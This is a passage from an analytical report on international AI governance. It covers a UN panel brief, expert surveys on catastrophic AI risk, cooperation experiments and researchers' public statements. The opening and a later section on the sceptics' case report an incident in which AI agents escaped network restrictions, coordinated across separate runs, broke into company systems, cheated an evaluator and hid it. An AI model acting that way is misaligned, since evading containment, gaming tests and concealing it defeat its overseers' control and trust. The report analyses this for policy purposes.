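The UN Panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports. Its first, published on 21 September, is about the breach of Hugging Face and describes what happened between May and July in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. Without a human directing the individual steps, AI agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

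According to a summary page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws mainly on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. The panel did not carry out its own investigation.

They offer two explanations for the breach. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which they consider more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and conceal it. If neglect was the main cause, OpenAI could prevent another breach with better security, and governments would have little reason to negotiate. But if training was the main cause, other companies that train agents in similar ways have the same problem. A single incident cannot show how much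 each contributed, although the UN Panel says that misaligned goals have also been observed in other cases.

The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. It makes no recommendations, but reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. Its finding that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, would support a modest international agreement. Governments could share incident reports at little cost, without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

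Press reports made the brief sound more prescriptive than it was. The press release suggested only that countries might now share a security problem that had so far been left largely to companies. The Hindustan Times turned this into a claim that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue", and also reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. If such coverage is typical, avoiding recommendations will only partly protect the UN Panel from the accusation that it makes policy.

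On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led the effort. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to the declaration's call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

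The declaration is weak evidence that governments were responding to science. Diplomats must have agreed most of its wording before the brief came out, and they had been able to read about the breach for two months. The breach probably helped prompt both documents. The declaration is also not a treaty, and 22 countries are less than an eighth of the UN's membership.

### The Global Dialogue and the 2027 report

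The resolution that created the UN Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the preliminary report appeared. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that its findings would be presented to governments there and that more than 30 of its members would attend.

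The Dialogue has no power to make binding rules, and governments did not commit in Geneva to any of the limits that the findings might justify. Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but that was too much to expect from a two-day discussion among governments that had only just received the report. The United States and China, which have most of the computing power, were also moving further apart, judging by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing written for a meeting later that month.

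The UN Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York in May. Its members will have had most of a year to write it, and governments could have more time to read it. Governments accepted the mercury assessment in 2003 but took six more years to agree to negotiate. If governments in New York only welcome the Panel's report, they will be roughly where the mercury process was in 2003. A request for a draft agreement, or even for a list of possible binding measures, would be a much stronger sign that binding rules might follow.

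### How the two assessments compare

| Subject | AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Could stall, continue or accelerate by 2030 | Has not slowed and may be accelerating |
| Safety tests | Do not reliably predict how a model behaves after release | Lag behind capabilities, and companies design most of them |
| AI agents | Harder to stop before they do damage, and still too unreliable for high-stakes work | A major change that existing oversight does not fit |
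| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities but are improving | Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, and either attackers or defenders could gain | Criminals use AI, and the balance depends partly on how fast defenders adopt it |
| Biological weapons | Novices may get help, but practical barriers are hard to assess | The expertise needed is falling, but the size of the danger is unknown |
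| Jobs | No effect on total employment, though demand for some junior workers seems to be falling | Young Americans in exposed jobs have lost ground, while Danish data show almost no effect |
| AI companions | A small share of users show signs of greater loneliness | Serious harm, including deaths |
| Persuasion | Works in experiments, but harmful use does not seem widespread | A threat to elections and democracy |
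| Privacy, bias and the environment | Left out of the second edition | Covered at length |

The UN Panel and the AI Safety Report agree on most of the dangers that a treaty might address. Their statements on loss of control are compatible because one is about what AI systems can do and the other is about how well people can restrain them. AI systems can be too limited to escape human control even when people lack reliable ways to restrain them. The UN Panel's executive summary omits the AI Safety Report's 2025 statement that some experts consider loss of control implausible, so someone who read only that summary would underestimate how divided the experts are.

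The two assessments differ most on persuasion, which the UN Panel treats as a much more serious concern than the AI Safety Report does. This may partly reflect who took part, since Ressa has spent much of her career studying disinformation. If so, Bengio's involvement in both assessments may partly explain why loss of control is prominent in both.

### How independent their agreement is

At least five of the UN Panel's 40 members, including Bengio, contributed to the AI Safety Report's first edition. Hoda Heidari was one of its writers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, although the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

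The shared sources probably matter more than the shared people. Both assessments rely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, and on data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. If METR's method overstated the pace of progress, both assessments would too. Their similar findings on jobs also seem to come from the same few studies. The AI Safety Report's second edition came out nearly five months before the preliminary report, so panel members writing in a hurry could start from a recent summary of the same literature. At the preliminary report's launch, Bengio used the AI Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma".

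The UN Panel reviews evidence that has already been assessed. It may catch mistakes in the earlier assessment, but it will not notice if the evidence itself is faulty. In the ozone case, governments had more independent opinions to compare, since the American and British reviews of about 1980 reached different conclusions.

However, 35 members, including both Chinese members, both Americans and the Russian, had no known part in the AI Safety Report's first edition and could have rejected its conclusions. Ressa said that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the work. She has an interest in saying so, but the members did publish a common text on time. Their agreement may help a treaty more than another set of measurements would, because officials who regard the AI Safety Report as a British or Western project would find it harder to say the same of the UN Panel. In Clark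 and colleagues' terms, the second assessment adds more legitimacy than credibility.

It is harder to know why those 35 members agreed. Bengio needed only to consider his reviewers' comments on the AI Safety Report, but on the UN Panel he had to win broad support from people he had not chosen. Their support is informative if they examined the evidence on loss of control and found it convincing, but it adds little to what he had already written if most of them work on other subjects and deferred to a Turing Award winner. In 2027, the UN Panel could help readers judge this by stating how many members doubted each main finding, and why. Its mandate already covers disagreements as well as consensus.

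## Expert disagreement about catastrophic AI risk

In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10%, but well-known specialists have given figures from zero to almost 100%. Neither the AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel estimates this probability, so surveys are the best measure of how divided the experts are. Governments have made treaties while scientists still disagreed about how large a danger was, but laboratory experiments suggest that cooperation becomes much harder when nobody knows at what point the danger begins.

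### What the surveys have found

AI Impacts, a small research project, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest results, which date from December 2024 but were published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The project invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and used 1,580 of them. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

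Earlier estimates were lower. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer to the newer question was also 5% in 2023, then doubled to 10% in a little over a year, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds.

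Wording also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extinction, depending on the version of the question. One version asked about people's inability to control AI, and another covered only the next 100 years. In the 2024 round, answers about timing varied much more. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. Since their answers about dates depend this much on wording, researchers probably do not have a firm probability of extinction in mind either.

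The low response rate is another problem. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but nobody knows the views of those who did not respond. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

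Surveying people who are interested in the subject can produce very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it started, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests. Its 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters, spent months making and debating predictions. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Even excluding the few participants who answered zero, individual estimates of extinction ranged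 from well under one in 100,000 to more than one in three.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Although superforecasters were the less worried group in 2022, they expected faster progress than the experts on this measure, giving a date of 2028. The public gave 2037.

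The panel also considered an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of people. *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, calls these surveys the best attempt it knows of to forecast AI. It concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the chance it will is worryingly high.

The panel's figures are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of panel members would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the error.

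A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts give their answers, see a summary of their colleagues' answers, and then reconsider. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that they gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduced further safeguards. Catastrophic harm here meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single very bad cyberattack could cost that much. About four in five of the participants who gave a region came from North America or Europe, and only two came from Africa, so officials elsewhere may not regard the study as representing them.

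| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts in the Delphi study | 2026 | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards | 10% |

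Two of these estimates are 10%, but they concern such different events that they do not support each other.

Researchers who take the risk seriously do not necessarily want to slow AI progress. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred faster global progress over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% preferred slower progress. A much larger share, 72%, supported more safety research. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about existing harms such as deepfakes.

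### Why experts disagree

The two sides may disagree because they haven't listened to each other. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists in the field, and 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

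By the end, the worried group still gave a median 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the questions they expected to narrow the gap most was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

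They disagreed less about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group gave 40%. So their main dispute was partly about how soon AI could do so much damage. According to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), they also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting that something unprecedented would happen this century. The worried group thought that building something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

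The 22 participants were too few to represent their profession, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. Their discussions also took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds. But the study suggests that more discussion alone will not settle the disagreement, so an assessment panel, which is largely a long discussion among experts, may not settle it either.

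Experts may also disagree because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other group expected advanced AI to act more like an agent with its own drives.

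Many respondents did not know the basic concepts of AI safety research. About 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

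Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is plausible, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Worried people may also be more likely to read about safety, and about a tenth of the sample already worked on it. Field gave respondents one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no clear effect on their views. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the reading should have changed views more, although a few minutes of reading may be too little to do so.

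The survey also found more common ground than its two clusters suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is probably the best-known sceptic. He argues that language models learn mainly by predicting text, understand the physical world poorly and cannot plan reliably, so they will not lead to human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, which people have because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers need not build that wish into machines. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they develop it, just as they made jet engines safe over decades of use.

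Many researchers share LeCun's doubts about current methods. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52% thought general human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough. But in the same survey, 30% considered it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. The sample is small, so these percentages are rough.

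The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for LeCun's argument about domination. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report that summarises the investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how a test was scored and cheat on it. Pursuing a high score was enough to make them dangerous, without any drive to dominate. The incident also shows that today's systems can do serious harm while it is still unsettled whether they will reach human-level intelligence. It does not show that they could resist a determined effort to stop them.

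The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public services adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can still do little damage if people limit its access, monitor it and can shut it down. They would therefore put more effort into making society resilient than into preventing anyone from building advanced systems.

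Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. The agents escaped partly because of poor security, which Narayanan and Kapoor would fix with ordinary controls, and people eventually stopped them. But the breach happened at a leading AI company during a security test, where one would expect such controls to be in place. Slow adoption also offers little protection if a system can cause damage from inside the laboratory, before any customer uses it.

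Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the probabilities themselves, arguing in a 2024 essay that a forecaster needs either similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that for AI extinction there is neither. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complains that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton as saying of the risk that "nobody knows how to estimate it", although he thought a 10% chance within a decade was not unreasonable.

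This is a good reason not to treat a survey's median as a measurement, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk. A government that does nothing acts as if the probability were low, and it has no better data for that estimate than the worried researchers have for their estimate of 10%.

The forecasting record also counts against the most confident sceptics. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it less. The 2022 tournament shows the same pattern. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025.

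Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge. Underestimating progress also differs from underestimating danger, because capable systems might be easy to control. Still, the group that gave the lowest probability of extinction had a poor record on a closely related question, so its estimates deserve somewhat less weight.

### Agreeing on behaviour but not on probability

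Members of an assessment panel can agree on everything AI systems have done so far and still disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things: developers build a powerful enough system, it pursues harmful goals, safeguards fail, and nobody can undo the damage. Someone who gives each step a 67% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, gets an overall probability of 20%. Someone who gives each step 19% gets about 0.13%. Answering "probably" instead of "probably not" at each step can therefore make the overall estimate more than 150 times higher. These two overall probabilities are roughly the medians in the institute's 2023 study.

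Laboratory tests and incident reports mostly cover the first two steps. Researchers can measure whether a model cheats, hides what it is doing or breaks into a computer. They have much less evidence about whether future safeguards would fail or the damage would be permanent. A sceptic and a worried expert can therefore accept the same account of the Hugging Face attack without changing their views much. A panel can narrow the disagreement by publishing an estimate for each step, which would show whether its members disagree about the technology or about how people would respond.

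Climate scientists had a similar long-running disagreement about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990 and 2013, and did not narrow it much until 2021, when it judged 2.5 to 4°C likely. Despite this uncertainty, governments adopted the climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement before 2021.

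The comparison is only partly encouraging for AI. The top of the climate range was three times the bottom, but even at the lowest figure warming would be harmful if emissions kept growing, so scientists at either end could support some action. A government that believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is zero has no reason to pay anything to prevent one, but most sceptics think the chance is above zero. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even a 0.12% chance would mean almost ten million expected deaths, which would justify some cheap precautions.

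### Why an unknown threshold makes cooperation harder

Uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be affects cooperation very differently from uncertainty about what would trigger it. Suppose ten countries can each buy units of safety at €1 billion per unit. If the total number of units falls below some threshold, every country loses €30 billion.

If everyone knows that the threshold is 100 units, each country can buy ten. A country that drops out saves €10 billion but causes the catastrophe and loses €30 billion, so it has good reason to pay if it trusts the others to pay too. This holds even if the loss could be anything from €20 billion to €40 billion.

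Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with every value equally likely. Each unit within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €3 billion to the ten countries together, but only €0.3 billion to the country that buys the unit. Since a unit costs €1 billion, each country does better by leaving the purchase to others. The countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which buying all 150 units would cost €150 billion and prevent €300 billion in losses, but no country has a selfish reason to buy any.

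A little uncertainty does much less harm. If the threshold lies between 95 and 105, each unit bought in that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €3 billion to the buyer. If the range is wider than 30 units, a unit is worth less to the buyer than it costs.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this reasoning with groups of ten students who played for real money. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. In the basic version, the group had to reach a threshold of 150 chips or every member would lose €15. In other versions, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but they did not have to keep their pledges.

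Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, whether or not they knew how large the loss would be. Among groups that did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed and almost none avoided the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg think this helps explain why governments agree on ambitious climate goals and then do too little to meet them.

Later experiments supported the result. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed sharply around the predicted dividing line. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold. Groups did worst when they did not know how likely the different thresholds were, the condition closest to that of AI. Groups did better when players showed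 early that they would contribute and share the cost fairly.

These players all knew the danger was real. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) instead varied how likely the loss was. They gave groups of six students €40 each and asked each group to contribute €120 in total. If a group fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. Half the groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

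Contributing nothing was sensible when the risk was 10%. A student who contributed a fair share of €20 kept €20, while one who contributed nothing kept €36 on average. The median researcher's estimate for AI is also 10%, but that risk could easily justify a treaty. The students had to give up half their money to remove a 10% risk of losing what they kept, and few proposals for AI safety would cost a country anything close to half its wealth.

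### Whether AI has a threshold, and whether governments behave like students

Scientists could look for a threshold in what AI systems can do, such as being able to copy themselves to other computers and keep running against their owners' wishes. Tests could show when a system is approaching that threshold. But the danger would also depend on the system's goals and on the defences around it, so the threshold would move as security improved. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure but less reliable, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less of it.

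Governments could still agree on a limit without claiming that crossing it would cause a catastrophe. They did this with the 50% cut in the Montreal Protocol and the 30% cut in sulphur emissions. Antarctic ozone did have a threshold, but scientists discovered this only after the Protocol. An agreed limit gives governments something to check, but it would probably need monitoring and penalties. The students, who had neither, also set targets and then missed them.

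The experiments also assume that safety depends on the total of everyone's contributions. That is roughly true of climate change, but a single developer could cause an AI catastrophe even if every other developer were careful, so persuading nine countries out of ten might achieve little.

Experiments in which students play for a few euros are a rough guide to how governments behave, because governments negotiate for years, answer to voters and can punish one another through trade. The main bargain over AI is also between two governments rather than ten, since the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If the €300 billion loss in the example fell on two countries, each would lose €150 billion. A unit of safety would then be worth €1.5 billion to each, more than its cost, so both would have reason to buy it even without knowing the threshold.

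That calculation leaves out military rivalry. When the students gave up chips, they had no reason to fear that another player would use those chips against them, but either government might expect its own restraint to give the other an advantage.

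## Public statements by AI researchers and what governments did with them

Since 2023, AI researchers have issued a series of public statements asking governments to act. Political leaders quoted some of them within months, and companies have made voluntary promises on the same subjects, but no statement has yet led to a binding international rule.

Unlike a scientific assessment, a public statement shows who is willing to sign it rather than what the evidence supports. The number of signatures is a minimum for how many people hold a view, but it is a poor guide to how common the view is, because nobody counts those who read the text and declined to sign. In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to oversee AI. That is about 2% of the number of researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey.

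### The nuclear petitions

Scientists also made public appeals to governments during the Cold War. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed a week before he died. Nine of its eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes. The signatories urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully, but they did not ask for a ban on nuclear tests.

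The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, private meetings where scientists from both sides discussed arms control. At one of these in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested detecting underground tests with sealed, automatic seismic stations. Khrushchev offered to accept such stations in a letter to Kennedy that December. This offer is probably the clearest link between the manifesto and the test ban talks, but it depended on a technical proposal that other scientists made seven years after the manifesto. The offer was never carried out because the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

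The chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the manifesto, then organised a petition that was much more specific, calling for an immediate international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. In January 1958 he gave it to the UN with the names of more than 9,000 scientists. They argued that fallout from every test damaged people's health and would cause more birth defects. By the end of that year all three nuclear powers had temporarily stopped testing.

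The Norwegian Nobel Committee thought Pauling had helped bring about the test ban, though it had an obvious reason to think well of its own laureate. It announced his peace prize on 10 October 1963, the day the ban entered into force. Its chairman, Gunnar Jahn, accepted that Pauling had not produced the treaty alone, but doubted that governments would have reached it without a scientist who kept warning the public.

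American politicians were less impressed at the time. In 1957, when Pauling was collecting his first signatures, President Eisenhower said that scientists seemed to be arguing outside their own fields and that the campaign looked almost organised. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered Pauling to name the people who had helped him gather signatures, and he refused.

I think the petition mattered mainly as part of the public alarm about fallout. That alarm had begun nearly four years earlier with the Lucky Dragon, and the UN radiation committee was already at work, so it is hard to say how much Pauling added. The petitioners had asked for an end to all tests, and they got only part of that in the treaty.

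### The AI statements and what followed them

The table lists the main statements on AI and the texts that governments or companies produced on the same subject within a year. A later text with similar wording was not necessarily a response to the statement.

| Statement and signatories | Request | Mention by politicians | Voluntary commitment | Binding international rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023. More than 1,000 people at first and later more than 30,000, including Bengio and Elon Musk | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A letter from a dozen members of the European Parliament | None to pause | None |
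| Extinction statement, May 2023. More than 350 people at first, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Speeches by the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024. Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Forbid certain AI behaviour, such as self-replication without human approval | Ministers' statement in Seoul, May 2024 | Promises by 16 companies in Seoul to set risk thresholds | None |
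| Singapore Consensus, May 2025. About 100 participants from 11 countries | Cooperate on a shared list of safety research | Support from Singapore's government, which hosted the meeting | None | None |
| Red lines call, September 2025. More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates | Agree on international limits by the end of 2026 | A reference to "capability thresholds" in the call by 20 countries, September 2026 | None | None |
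| Superintelligence statement, October 2025. Eventually more than 100,000 people | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No government adopted the ban | None | None |
| Appeal by AI workers in the United States, 2026. More than 1,000 people | Slow the development of AI | A warning about the pace of development in the same call | None | None |
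| Containment letter, October 2026. About 400 scientists from 34 countries | Create an international body for containment standards and incident reports | The Paris Call, November 2026 | Promises in the Paris Call on testing and incidents | None |

Governments adopted some binding rules of their own in this period. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety test results, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But European lawmakers had been working on the Act since 2021 and were already discussing rules for such models when the 2023 statements appeared. The order and the Act are the best evidence that the statements influenced binding rules, but that evidence is not strong.

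The extinction statement made the vaguest request in the table and had the most powerful signatories. It was one sentence long and specified no policy, so the heads of the companies building the systems could sign it without committing their companies to anything. Complying with the pause letter would have required those companies to stop work, and none of them stopped.

Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), the organisers' press release, urged governments to reach an international agreement on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the limits were to be operating by then, with robust enforcement. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the call, but their chief executives did not. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, suggests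 that the executives did not sign because this statement, unlike the extinction statement, called for binding rules.

The signatories did not specify the limits themselves. According to Jackson, they suggested that countries draft red lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, international forums endorse them, and governments eventually negotiate a treaty. That was a lot to do in 15 months. By late November 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines. Transformer had predicted little concrete action, mainly because the US government opposed international rules of this kind.

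The Beijing scientists had been more specific. They wanted to prevent AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, carrying out cyberattacks on their own or deceiving their developers. Ten weeks later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union listed self-replication and deception among the possible causes of severe risk, and agreed to work on thresholds. The two statements closely resemble each other, but both groups may have taken the idea of self-replication from companies and outside testers, who had been checking models for it since 2023. China did not join the ministers' statement, although prominent Chinese scientists had signed the one in Beijing.

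### How one sentence reached Bletchley

The extinction statement is the one most likely to have influenced governments. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking at it very carefully. Eight days after publication, Britain announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety.

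In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel for AI modelled on the IPCC. Sunak quoted it in October, a few days before the summit, and also proposed a global expert panel, but he told people not to lose sleep over the risk.

On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction. They agreed to cooperate on identifying risks and to support research, but set no limits on what companies could build. The AI Safety Report also came out of this summit, so governments commissioned the assessment after researchers had made a public statement.

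Britain might well have held a summit on AI without the extinction statement. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and their joint account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. All three executives then signed the statement. GPT-4 had come out in March, the G7 had begun its own talks on AI in May, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on the subject.

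The statement probably had more effect on the agenda. A prime minister who spoke about human extinction on his own authority would have risked sounding ridiculous, but Sunak could quote hundreds of specialists. It may also have helped that some of them built AI systems and so seemed to be warning against their own products.

### The call by 20 countries in September 2026

Company executives also had an important influence in September 2026, when Norway and Finland called for international control of the most advanced AI. In an interview five days earlier, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he found it thought-provoking that the heads of the three largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own businesses (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms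 manufacturers had said they were losing control of what they made. He said this was why he had been contacting his counterparts abroad.

The same article mentions the appeal by more than 1,000 AI workers and a warning from Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. But Støre himself emphasised the executives' concerns. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) likewise reports that he described the initiative as a response to concerns from company representatives.

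The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders called for:

- companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks
- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain scientific expertise
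- UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds

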